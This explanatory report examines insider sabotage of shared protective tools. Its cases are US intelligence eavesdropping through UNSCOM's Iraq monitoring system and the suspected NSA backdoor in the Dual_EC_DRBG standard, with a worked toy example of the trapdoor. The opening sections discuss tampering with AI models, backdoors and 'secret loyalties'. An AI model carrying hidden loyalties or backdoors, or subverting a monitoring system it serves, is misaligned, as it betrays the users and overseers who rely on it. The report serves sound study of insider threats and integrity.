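# Insider factions and the sabotage of safety-motivated projects

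## What it means for a faction to corrupt a shared tool

Between 1991 and 1998, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons, using staff and equipment that member governments lent them. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that United States intelligence had used the inspectors' monitoring system for its own purposes, eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. Much about the episode remains in dispute, but the pattern is common. People who share a protective aim often build a tool together, such as an inspection system, an encryption standard, a software library or an AI model, and some of them may come to want it to do something the others never agreed to.

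A *coalition* is a set of people or organisations that work together toward an agreed aim, whether or not they share an employer. The governments behind the Iraq inspections formed one, and so do the staff of a single AI company who work under its safety rules. A *faction* is a group within the coalition that acts together on its own view of the aim, or on a different aim. In practice, a faction can be one person. The *shared tool* is the technology the coalition builds and relies on, and its *stated aims* are the purposes and rules the coalition declared for it. An *insider* is any person or member organisation with legitimate access to the tool. *Sabotage* is a deliberate change or act by an insider that makes the tool work against its stated aims.

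A careless bug is not sabotage, however much damage it does. To count as sabotage, a change must conflict with the purpose the coalition declared for the tool, not just with somebody's idea of what the tool should be for. Charters and mission statements leave room for argument, though, and a faction that alters a tool may well claim to be the only party still faithful to its purpose.

Security specialists use the word "insider" in two ways. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, reserve it for people who abuse an organisation's trust and so put the organisation at risk of harm, which makes every insider a suspect by definition. The British government's authority for personnel security once used the word in much the same sense. In 2023 it switched to a definition that covers anybody who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them, and it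 now calls the dangerous minority "insider threats". The neutral sense suits factions better because it identifies people by their access and leaves an accuser to show guilt. Access matters, according to Martin and Mercer, because insiders know the organisation and its security arrangements and may have authority over others. They add that the insiders who could do the most harm are those recruited by a capable outside power.

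### Dissent, theft and two kinds of change

Accusations of sabotage often conflate four kinds of conduct that call for different responses. *Dissent* is open disagreement that the coalition knows about, and it includes objection, refusal, resignation and public criticism. Dissenters may delay a project, damage its reputation or even end it without altering the tool the coalition approved. Employers have an interest in describing their critics as disloyal, so an employer's accusation of sabotage doesn't by itself prove that sabotage occurred.

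*Theft* and *leaking* carry information out of the coalition but leave the tool unchanged. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using a hidden device to intercept conversations, alleging that he had put a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room (US Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model), source code or customer data (ABC News, *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug*, 2026).

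The case has since become harder to interpret. Varona (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI Engineer To Be Released On Bond In Bugging Case*, reported on 24 November that a judge had ordered the engineer's release. *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, in The Times of Israel, says prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government. But they also reported 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay. The charge, even if a jury accepts all of it, concerns eavesdropping and doesn't involve any change to a model or to code.

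Security specialists call this the difference between *confidentiality* and *integrity*. A system has confidentiality if its secrets stay secret, and integrity if nobody has altered it secretly or without authority. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives the theft of model weights as an example of a threat to confidentiality, and a *backdoor* as an example of a threat to integrity. A backdoor is a hidden feature that gives its maker a power over the system that other users do not know about. Either property can fail without the other. A thief can copy a model without changing how it works for its rightful owners. Anyone may read the code of an open-source library, but its users still depend on nobody having tampered with it.

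Defences against theft may do little against tampering, because controls that prevent copying will not stop an engineer whose job is to make changes. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has had far too little attention. The research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting model weights from theft, and they find no equivalent for tampering. They add that tampering is harder to spot in an AI model than in ordinary software, because much of a model's behaviour comes from its training data rather than from code that a reviewer could read. They use "sabotage" only for attacks that make a model worse at its work, and "subversion" for attacks that make it serve the attacker. The extreme case of subversion is *secret loyalties*, which are undisclosed dispositions to advance a particular actor's interests. This report uses "sabotage" more broadly, to cover both kinds of attack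 when an insider carries them out on a shared tool against its stated aims.

An *unauthorised change* alters the tool without the approval of whoever the coalition's rules put in charge. This is the classic form of sabotage, but the two only partly overlap. An engineer who slips an unreviewed repair into a library breaks the rules but may make the library safer. The breach still matters because colleagues who discover it learn that someone can change the tool without their seeing it, and a later change may be harmful.

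The most awkward category is the authorised change that users are not told about. A company may decide, through its proper channels, that its chatbot will do less for certain requests and give no sign of it. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from changes that are secret *or* unauthorised, so under this definition approval alone does not clear the company. Whether the change amounts to sabotage depends on the company's stated aims. It works against a promise to be open with users about the product's limits, but may not work against a promise only to prevent harm.

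Whether an action is authorised also depends on whose rules one uses. An intelligence officer attached to an international inspection team could have written orders from his own government but no permission from the inspectors. Within a single firm, the chain of command usually determines who can authorise an action. In a coalition of organisations, there may be no one whose approval binds them all, so each member can truthfully say that it authorised its own actions.

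### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the standard account of what unhappy members can do openly. When a firm's product gets worse, or an organisation or state goes wrong, its customers or members can leave, which Hirschman called *exit*, or stay and try to change matters by complaint, petition or protest, which he called *voice*. A credible threat to leave gives weight to a complaint, but where leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. *Loyalty* is an attachment that affects the choice between exit and voice by holding people back from leaving, which gives voice time to work.

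Covert sabotage fits none of Hirschman's categories very well. Saboteurs do not leave, because they need their access to carry out the act, and they do not complain, because a complaint would draw attention to them. The forms of voice that Hirschman described all work by reaching the management, a higher authority or the public, although his broad definition of voice, as any attempt to change an objectionable state of affairs instead of escaping from it, could include sabotage if read literally.

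Hirschman valued exit and voice because they carry information. Managers can learn from falling sales or a letter of resignation that something has gone wrong while there is still time to repair it. When a faction secretly changes a shared tool, the coalition goes on believing that the tool works, and has no occasion to correct either the tool or the grievance behind the change. Sabotage can also be partly voice, as when a maintainer protests by breaking his own software library so that every user notices.

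A saboteur can betray his colleagues out of loyalty to the project's aim as he understands it, or to a government or employer that they know nothing about. Hirschman's scheme gives a reason to look for trouble where complaints go unanswered and leaving is very hard. This is a hypothesis about causes that only evidence about actual insiders can confirm.

### The unilateralist's curse

A coalition can also come to harm without a traitor in it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which each member can take some action alone. Members want to act only if doing so would serve the common good, but each judges the action's value with some error. If the action is harmful, most members may see this, but a single member who thinks it beneficial can still take it, so the outcome depends on whoever overestimates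 its value most. Similarly, the winner of an auction is likely to overpay because the highest bid tends to come from whoever has most overestimated the prize.

Suppose each member independently has a 0.05 probability of wrongly favouring a harmful act. All *n* members judge correctly with probability 0.95^n, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^n. Although each member's error rate stays the same, this chance rises from 5% for one person to about 23% for five and 64% for twenty, passing 50% at fourteen.

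Bostrom and colleagues derive the individual error rate from the size of the harm. Each member's estimate is the true value of the act plus a random error, and the error rate is the chance that this error makes a bad act look good. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit, each member has about a 16% chance of misjudging an act that does one unit of harm. With four members, the chance that at least one misjudges it is about one half. The 5% in the worked example corresponds to a harm of about 1.64 units, so that act is plainly bad relative to the size of the members' errors. When the harm is milder and sensible people disagree about it, somebody will nearly always go ahead.

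The assumption of independence matters a lot, because colleagues who read the same memos and share the same fears will tend to err together. In the extreme case, where either all of them are wrong or none are, the chance of a mistake falls back to 5%, however many there are.

The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one member can block an act. If each of twenty people can veto a good change, and each has a 0.05 probability of wrongly opposing it, the change fails 64% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling, and their examples include treaties that every signatory must ratify and the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A software project that responded to one rogue change by requiring everyone's consent to all future changes would block the harmful ones, but also many necessary repairs.

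"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that when each member of a group can act or block alone, members should become less ready to do so, by enough to cancel the resulting bias toward unilateral action. One way is to pool their data and reasoning before anyone acts. Another, for when discussion is impossible or fails to produce agreement, is for each member to ask what the act is probably worth *given that* everyone else has considered it and declined. In one version of the model, a lone decider should act if the estimated value of acting is above zero, a member of a pair only if it is above 0.54 units, and a member of a group of four only if it is above 1.

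The remaining way is to keep one's opinion but hand over the decision to law and custom, a majority vote or even an arbitrary member. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of letting the tallest person decide. In the group of twenty, this reduces the chance of error from 64% to 5%.

A majority vote lowers the risk further. In the group of five, three members would have to be wrong at once, which happens about 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent. Requiring one colleague's agreement cuts the risk from 23% to about 2%. In the group of twenty, the same rule leaves a risk of about 26% if a member can keep asking colleagues until one agrees. Neither rule helps if everyone shares the same mistake.

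Anyone who plans a covert change has given up most of these remedies, because pooling reasons or calling a vote would reveal the plan. They can still privately discount their own judgment and hold an imaginary vote. Bostrom and colleagues also recommend the imaginary vote, in which a person acts only if they judge that most of those able to act would approve. People who hide a change from their colleagues usually expect that most would not approve.

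Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to the principle themselves. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the American war in Vietnam, though most people with clearance to read them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that, on the historical record, it is not at all clear that universal conformity would have done more good than harm. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, uses that concession to argue for the claim in its title. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember successful mavericks better than failures, that the imaginary electorate could include outsiders, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some excess unilateral action did them good.

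The objection is strong for an organisation where fear already keeps people quiet, since more conformity would make them even less likely to speak up. It is weaker as a defence of secretly changing a tool, because users cannot judge a hidden change or the people who made it, as the public could judge Ellsberg after reading the documents he released.

### Five questions for any case

The unilateralist's curse explains only sincere mistakes. An insider who acts from a grudge, for money or on behalf of a foreign intelligence service is not trying to serve the common good, so he has not made a mistake about it. But he and a sincere unilateralist might make the same change to the same line of code, and no one could tell from the change alone which of them made it.

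Five questions apply to every case. The first is who changed what, because an accusation that identifies no alteration to the tool may turn out to concern dissent or a leak. The second is what authority they acted on, and whether it came from the coalition or from only one member. The third is their motive, for which the evidence is usually weakest, since much of it comes from the accused or from people with a reason to blame them. The fourth is how others found the change, whether through a review designed to catch it, an outsider's measurements, or luck. The fifth is how the change harmed the shared aim. That harm includes any damage the altered tool did and the loss of trust among partners who, having found one hidden change, now have reason to doubt every part of the tool that they cannot inspect.

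## UN arms inspections in Iraq and the American listening system

The inspections in Iraq were a condition of the ceasefire that ended the 1991 Gulf War. On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which obliged Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find the chemical and biological weapons and the missiles, supervise their destruction and then monitor Iraqi sites for attempts to rebuild them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did the same for the nuclear programme, with UNSCOM's help. Under the resolution, the embargo on Iraqi oil would end only when Iraq had complied.

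UNSCOM had broad rights but few resources of its own. Its staff could enter any site, install monitoring equipment and communicate by radio or satellite without restriction, but it received no money from UN members' regular dues. According to the UN, UNSCOM had spent nearly $120 million in cash by the end of 1996, mainly from frozen Iraqi assets, and the aircraft, equipment and experts that governments lent it were worth about twice that. By April 1997, more than 1,000 people from over 40 countries had served on its inspection teams.

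Many of UNSCOM's experts came from armed forces and intelligence agencies, where most weapons experts work. "The Red Cross doesn't have chemical weapons experts," Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, told Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*. She reported that the commission had no way to vet the people it borrowed. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who succeeded the Swede Rolf Ekeus as chairman in July 1997, said in a Frontline interview, *Richard Butler*, that each expert signed an agreement not to pass information to unauthorised people while working for UNSCOM. But he took it for granted that they would brief their own governments when they got home. In the early years somebody, apparently Russian according to commission officials, was also warning Iraq of inspections in advance.

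### Shake the Tree, the eavesdropping UNSCOM knew about

In June 1995 Ekeus gave the Security Council a fairly positive report on Iraq's disarmament. Two months later Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former director of several weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and it became clear how much Iraq had hidden. In *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (Sutterlin, 2000), Duelfer said that Ekeus did not want to be fooled again. UNSCOM set up a unit to investigate the concealment. The unit targeted the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization, which guarded Saddam and also moved weapons material to keep it from inspectors.

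The resulting operation was code-named Shake the Tree. Inspectors timed their visits so they could watch and listen as the Iraqis moved things. According to Time, Israeli intelligence supplied the scanners, inspectors carried them in backpacks, and British analysts worked through thousands of hours of tape, 99% of it useless. In March 1998, American military intelligence officers entered Iraq as UNSCOM staff and instead planted automatic devices that sent the intercepts by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency.

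UNSCOM had authorised this eavesdropping but did not control the information it produced. In the Washington Post of 6 January 1999, Gellman (1999) quotes a September 1996 memo in which Ekeus complained to the director of the CIA that UNSCOM had carried out three "special collection missions" and had seen none of the data. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the Americans later gave Butler and Duelfer the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. American officials conceded to Time that the devices had picked up details that were moderately helpful for choosing bombing targets. They blamed this on Iraq's use of the same men to guard its president and its weapons.

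### The antennas in the relay stations

On 2 March, Gellman (1999) reported a separate operation that, according to his sources, UNSCOM had neither authorised nor benefited from. It grew out of the camera system that UNSCOM used to watch distant sites, which began in May 1993 and eventually covered more than 300 arms installations and research facilities. For the first three years the cameras recorded onto tape, which inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, through relay stations that boosted the signal.

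American technicians installed and maintained the new system. Gellman's sources, unnamed US government employees, told him that these technicians were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas inside the relay stations, some of them near important junctions of the Iraqi army's communications. Iraqi commanders spoke to their infantry and armoured units over microwave links, which run in narrow beams from hilltop to hilltop and are hard to intercept from aircraft or satellites. The relay stations, which UNSCOM had good reason to build, let the Americans listen from the ground. They heard mostly ordinary military traffic, and one inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps.

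Washington was already listening to Iraq through Shake the Tree, but it wanted a hidden system as well. An American official explained that his government wanted access that did not depend on a multinational body, which "might or might not continue to operate as it was operating". Officials told Gellman that they had considered the danger of discrediting international arms control, and had accepted it because the stakes were high and discovery seemed unlikely. Bostrom and colleagues' model of the unilateralist's curse fits this decision quite well, because one member of the coalition estimated by itself a harm that would fall on all of them.

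The Americans told neither Ekeus nor Butler. Gellman's sources said that the CIA told Duelfer, partly to keep headquarters staff from getting in the way. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. The American Air Force colonel who directed UNSCOM's operations apparently knew much less. He clashed repeatedly with the system's chief designer, who said very little about his "maintenance" trips, and Washington eventually recalled the colonel.

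UNSCOM's technical staff also noticed bursts of radio transmission from the ground whenever American U-2 spy planes flew over, but could not find the source. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted signals too, and guessed in a message to Tehran that the Americans were running a listening operation from the UN's Baghdad headquarters. The British intercepted his message and asked the NSA in May 1997 what was going on. Gellman's sources said that the NSA gave no explanation. The public learned of the antennas from officials who talked to a reporter some time after the operation had stopped.

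Whether this counts as sabotage is debatable, because the cameras kept working, and worked better than they had with tape. Banerjee and Aarne's term "subversion", meaning a change that makes a system serve the attacker, is more exact. But an inspection system must also convince the inspected country, and the governments that supervise the system, that it only inspects. The American officials who approved the antennas knew they put that trust at risk.

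### Conflicting accounts

The Clinton administration's account changed over two months. At a briefing on 7 January 1999, a senior official told reporters that the United States had not put agents on UN teams, and as late as 23 February a State Department spokesman dismissed talk of espionage inside UNSCOM as material for Saddam's propaganda. When Gellman asked about the relay stations, the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department all declined to repeat a categorical denial. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, White House spokesman David Leavy said that everything the United States had done was to support UNSCOM, but he would not discuss whether it had kept UNSCOM uninformed. Declining to comment does not prove the allegations, but it is telling that officials gave up a denial they had been making a week earlier.

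Butler told Frontline that he could not rule the story out: "I can't know what I don't know." He said that if others had "piggy-backed" on UNSCOM, they had been wrong to do so. According to Gellman, Butler said in private that if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". Ekeus himself did not believe it. He pointed out that Iraqi counterintelligence took the relay stations apart all the time and would have spotted anything that did not belong. This is the best technical objection to Gellman's account, but it is not decisive. Intelligence agencies are practised at hiding equipment from such searches, and Time described how American teams built interceptors into lamps, signposts and building gutters.

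In January, confidants of Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, told Gellman that Annan had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped the United States build an intelligence system aimed at the regime. But a senior aide, speaking on the record after consulting Annan, said that he had no knowledge of any such thing. Some of the confidants admitted that Annan wanted to press Butler to resign, which gave them a reason to leak. The leaks concerned eavesdropping in which UNSCOM had taken part, so they do not support the story of the hidden antennas.

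Scott Ritter, a former US Marine who led many of the concealment inspections, resigned in 1998. He accused Washington first of holding the inspectors back and later of infiltrating them. In his book, he wrote that nine CIA officers were on an inspection team that was in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996, though The New York Times observed that he did not offer proof of all his claims. Butler accused him of switching between incompatible explanations and of basing one of them on a meeting with Secretary of State Madeleine Albright that never took place. Ritter knew Shake the Tree first-hand, having persuaded the Israelis to provide the scanners, which makes his account of it much more credible than his wider theory of American motives.

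Iraq had accused the inspectors of espionage all along, while UNSCOM and the United States replied that Iraqi deceit made intrusive methods necessary. Gellman concluded that both claims were true.

Only part of this has been officially confirmed. In January 1999 the administration acknowledged installing equipment to intercept the coded radio traffic of Iraq's security services, but maintained that UNSCOM had asked it to. The evidence for the hidden antennas still comes mainly from Gellman's unnamed officials and the documents they described. Ekeus later became more critical of the Americans. Musings on Iraq's *UN Inspectors and CIA Spying on Iraq* (2018) recounts a Swedish Radio interview in which he accused them of manipulating the inspections, trying to locate Saddam and wanting to provoke crises that would justify military action. His accusations support the charge of misuse but do not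 establish what was inside the relay stations. The media critics at FAIR found that by 2002 The New York Times and The Washington Post were describing the spying as an Iraqi allegation, though their own reporters had reported it as fact three years before.

### What ended UNSCOM

The inspections had stopped before the first detailed stories about eavesdropping appeared in January 1999, so the stories cannot have caused the break. Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October. It let inspectors back briefly in November but kept obstructing them. In December Butler withdrew his staff ahead of American and British air strikes, which ran from 16 to 19 December. Iraqi suspicion of spying may have contributed to the break, since Iraq had already tried to exclude American inspectors and U-2 flights in October 1997. But if Iraq knew about the antennas, it never produced one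 as evidence.

Duelfer's explanation centers on the embargo. Ekeus used to tell the Iraqis that once he reported full compliance, Washington would find it very hard to keep the embargo going. The Iraqis seemed interested for years, Duelfer said, but in August 1998 they made "a firm decision" to give up on ending the embargo that way. They had some reason to, because Albright had given a speech that many took to mean that sanctions would last as long as Saddam did. According to Responsible Statecraft (2023), Ekeus believed that the Clinton administration had given her the job of making sure the Council kept the sanctions in place. Butler thought this explanation was too easy on Iraq. He blamed Saddam, who had cheated from the first day and dragged out a one-year job that was still unfinished after eight.

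By then the Security Council could no longer put much pressure on Iraq. Russia, France and China wanted to end the active search for old weapons, lift sanctions and rely on monitoring, while the United States and Britain insisted on full disarmament first. After the bombing, Iraq said it would not take UNSCOM back without a new leader and structure, and a few weeks later it ruled out all inspections.

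Iraqi obstruction and the dispute over sanctions stopped UNSCOM's work, and the bombing turned the suspension into a complete break. The spying did its damage afterwards, when it was reported in January and February. Arms Control Today judged that the reports may have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility, and its supporters could then hardly argue for sending the same commission back. On 4 February Butler announced that he would not seek another term. Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000) reports that the CIA told Congress in August 2000 that Iraq had also dismantled the UN's cameras and air sensors.

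### The Amorim panel and UNMOVIC

At the end of January 1999 the Security Council asked the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim to chair a panel on how to restart inspections. Fourteen of the panel's twenty members, including Duelfer, came from UNSCOM or the IAEA. The panel published its report in *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established* (Amorim, 1999), less than four weeks after Gellman's article. Most of the report concerns weapons, but several recommendations address the weaknesses that the spying had exploited.

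The panel wanted the UN to employ inspectors directly wherever it could and to limit its use of experts whom governments supplied for free. Long-term staff would come under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN officials to take instructions from any government. Intelligence was to flow only from governments to inspectors, and nobody was to use the monitoring system for purposes the Council had not set. The panel also asked for independent funding, independent purchasing of new monitoring technology, and written specifications for all monitoring equipment, "including power units". The specifications come closest to addressing the problem of the relay stations, because a technician can check the contents of a device against them.

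On 17 December 1999 the Council adopted Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Eleven members voted for it, and China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *A Year After US-UK Bombing of Iraq, Security Council Adopts New Resolution* (1999). Annan nominated Ekeus to lead UNMOVIC, but the Council would not agree and settled on Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA.

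Blix's organisational plan, which the United Nations (2000) published in April 2000, turned much of Amorim's advice into rules. UNSCOM had relied mainly on staff seconded and paid by governments. UNMOVIC would pay its own staff, including specialists called up for particular missions, and would accept experts provided free of charge only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. Only Blix and one office would receive intelligence from governments, and the head of that office would share sensitive material only with people Blix named. One division would install and maintain all the equipment, so whichever country had lent the engineers would no longer be responsible for a relay station. Iraqi oil sales under the UN's oil-for-food programme funded UNMOVIC, as they had helped fund UNSCOM in its last two years.

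The new rules had drawbacks. By April 2000 about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and those who remained on government contracts had to compete for UN posts. According to a Washington Institute forum report, Blix resisted Council members who hoped to placate Iraq by keeping experienced arms-control specialists out. The report also notes that Resolution 1284 gave the Council a much larger part in managing UNMOVIC than it had had with UNSCOM. The inspectors became less dependent on Washington but more exposed to disagreements among the major powers.

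Iraq did not admit UNMOVIC until November 2002, and the inspectors left in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion, so the new arrangements were used in the field for less than four months. The clearest evidence of independent judgment from that period comes from the IAEA's work. The United States claimed that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. In SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, a former inspector recalls that the nuclear team examined the purchase records, manufacturing and stockpiles of an Iraqi rocket programme and concluded that the tubes were for rockets. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, later confirmed this.

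The episode shows that inspectors could contradict the most powerful government on the Council, but not whether any government had tampered with their equipment. There is no well-known report like Gellman's about UNMOVIC. That is mildly reassuring at best, because by Gellman's account the antennas in UNSCOM's relay stations had been installed and were gone before the public heard of them.

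## Dual_EC_DRBG: a suspected NSA backdoor in an encryption standard

Amorim's panel wanted written specifications for UN inspection equipment, but a written specification can contain a backdoor. Many cryptographers believe this happened with Dual_EC_DRBG ("Dual EC"), a method of generating random numbers that the NSA supplied and NIST, the American standards agency, standardised in 2006. The suspected backdoor depends on two points printed in the standard. Several experts noticed the danger before the standard came out, but NIST dropped the method only after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked NSA files in 2013.

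Encryption needs numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. When two computers set up a secure connection, each picks a secret number, and they use these numbers to agree on the key that encrypts their messages. As Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) explain in *Dual EC*, a computer gathers a little physical randomness and stretches it with a *pseudorandom number generator*, a fixed procedure that turns a short secret value into a long stream of random-looking numbers. Anyone who learns the generator's internal state can calculate everything it will produce next. Some of the stream becomes public, because computers setting up a connection also send each other unencrypted, single-use numbers called *nonces*. A good generator must therefore make it impossible to work out the secret outputs from the public ones.

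### How the committees came to adopt it

Most programmers do not assess random number generators themselves. They rely on standards bodies, above all the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes security standards for the government's unclassified computers. Companies around the world also adopt its standards. The law directs NIST to consult the NSA, as NIST (2014) explained in a press release.

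The NSA both protects American communications and breaks into other people's, so it has reason to want both strong and weak encryption standards. Its record with NIST was mixed. In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report from the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, contributing experts recalled that in the 1970s the NSA had strengthened part of the Data Encryption Standard against an attack that academics had not yet discovered. But it had also pressed for a shorter key, which weakened the cipher.

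In 1998 X9, a private financial-industry committee accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), began writing a standard for generating random numbers, and in 2003 it added Dual EC to the draft. NIST developed its own version, Special Publication 800-90, in parallel. The same people wrote both, according to *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, a talk by Kelsey, one of the two authors from NIST. The NIST version offered four generators, two from NIST and two from the NSA.

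The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had its own draft without Dual EC, which 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved. The American delegation objected to the whole document and sent a 153-page replacement based on the ANSI draft. ISO published a standard containing Dual EC in 2005.

NIST followed with its own standard in June 2006, naming two of its staff, Elaine Barker and John Kelsey, as authors. As far as Bernstein and colleagues know, no document published at the time identified the NSA as the source of Dual EC. Kelsey did not specialize in this kind of mathematics. In an internal draft, he asked whether "one of the NSA guys" could check the passage on Dual EC's security and added, "I'm really blowing smoke here."

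### How the backdoor would work

An elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Cryptographers use whole numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so the curve has a finite number of points. They add two points by a rule that gives a third, and repeated addition gives multiplication, so 3Q means Q + Q + Q. A computer can multiply a point by an enormous number almost instantly, but on a large, well-chosen curve, nobody has published a practical way to find *n* from Q and *n*Q.

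Dual EC has two public points, P and Q, and a secret number *s*, which is its state. Write x(·) for the x-coordinate of a point, as Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) do in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*. At each step the generator computes:

output: r = x(sQ)

next state: s′ = x(sP)

Now suppose someone knows a number *e* such that P = eQ. They see the output *r*, and the curve's equation gives them the point sQ, except for the sign of its y-coordinate, which doesn't affect the result. They multiply this point by *e*:

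e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. The attacker now has this state without having learned *s*, and can run the generator forward to predict all its later outputs, including the secret ones.

A tiny curve is enough to show this. Take y² = x³ + 2x + 2, with remainders after division by 17, and let Q = (5, 1). The first nine multiples of Q are:

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
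|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nQ | (5, 1) | (6, 3) | (10, 6) | (3, 1) | (9, 16) | (16, 13) | (0, 6) | (13, 7) | (7, 6) |

The next nine points have the same x-coordinates in reverse order, so 10Q shares its x-coordinate with 9Q, 11Q with 8Q, and so on. 19Q is the curve's zero, and the sequence then repeats, so 27Q is the same point as 8Q.

Let *e* be 3, so that P = 3Q = (10, 6), and let the secret state be 9. The generator outputs the x-coordinate of 9Q, which is 7. Its next state is the x-coordinate of 9P = 27Q = 8Q, which is 13. An eavesdropper who sees 7 finds that (7, 6) is on the curve and triples it to get (13, 7), so the new state must be 13. The next output will be the x-coordinate of 13Q, which is 16, and the one after that will be 9.

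On this toy curve, anyone can find *e* by listing the multiples of Q until they reach P. P-256, the curve that the best-studied products used, has about 2²⁵⁶ points, so *e* would be a number of roughly 78 digits, and there would be far too many multiples to try. A shortcut would break elliptic-curve cryptography in general, as Checkoway and colleagues point out. But whoever chose the points could have picked a secret number, multiplied P by it to get Q, and calculated *e* from that number without searching. In the toy example, Q = 13P, and *e* is 3 because 3 × 13 is 39, one more than twice 19. Designers who wanted to prove that they had no such number could have used a public random procedure to generate Q.

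The real generator withholds 16 of the 256 bits of each output, so an eavesdropper has to test 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible points against later output, which a computer can do easily. Withholding 48 bits would leave about 280 trillion candidates, which is around the practical limit according to Checkoway and colleagues. Real software can make the attack harder by revealing less output or mixing in other data. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* reports that the difficulty varies between the encryption libraries of RSA Security, Microsoft and the open-source OpenSSL project.

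### Warnings before and after publication

In October 2004, Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key", meaning that somebody had picked a secret number and multiplied by it to get Q. He wrote that Q could also have been generated by an open procedure, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Ten years later, Kelsey wrote that he hadn't realized at the time why this was significant.

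By January 2005, two cryptographers at Certicom had worked out the backdoor and described it in a patent application, along with ways to avoid it. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the problem to the ANSI committee that year. According to Kelsey, the NSA responded that it had "generated (P,Q) in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used these points to qualify for government certification. The NSA thought it reasonable to let other users generate their own points.

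The committees added a procedure for generating new points, but NIST's text recommended the NSA's points, and a product had to include them to be certified. Kelsey said nobody seemed to have ever used the procedure.

In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian mathematician, sent NIST a paper on a different flaw: Dual EC's output was biased, with some values appearing slightly too often. He thought the flaw did modest practical harm but was unacceptable in a generator whose selling point was its mathematical rigour. In May Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, in Eindhoven, improved his attack and called the generator insecure.

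The bias arose because the generator discarded too few bits of each x-coordinate. Discarding many more would have removed most of the bias and closed the backdoor, because an eavesdropper would have had far too many bits to guess. The bias nevertheless remained in the standard. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who later reviewed the affair, wrote that the NSA said no repair was needed and that NIST accepted this. He suggested that the NSA may have been protecting the backdoor, though this is an inference about its motives.

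The wider field heard about the backdoor in August 2007, when Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow gave a short talk at the Crypto conference. They showed that whoever had chosen the points could have kept the means to predict the output, but they did not accuse the NSA of anything. The security writer Bruce Schneier then advised readers of Wired not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it would not withdraw the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. The cr.yp.to blog post *NIST's cryptographic standardization process* (2014) counts 73 validation certificates that NIST issued for Dual EC products between July 2008 and March 2014.

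NIST staff later explained that the Defense Department was already using Dual EC as specified, and that they had thought a backdoor unlikely. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer who also reviewed the affair, thought existing use was a very weak argument. Two devices can communicate without using the same random-number generator, so NIST could have allowed a new Q without disrupting anyone. NIST staff accepted that they had asked "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" (another word for a backdoor) when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that *could* have one.

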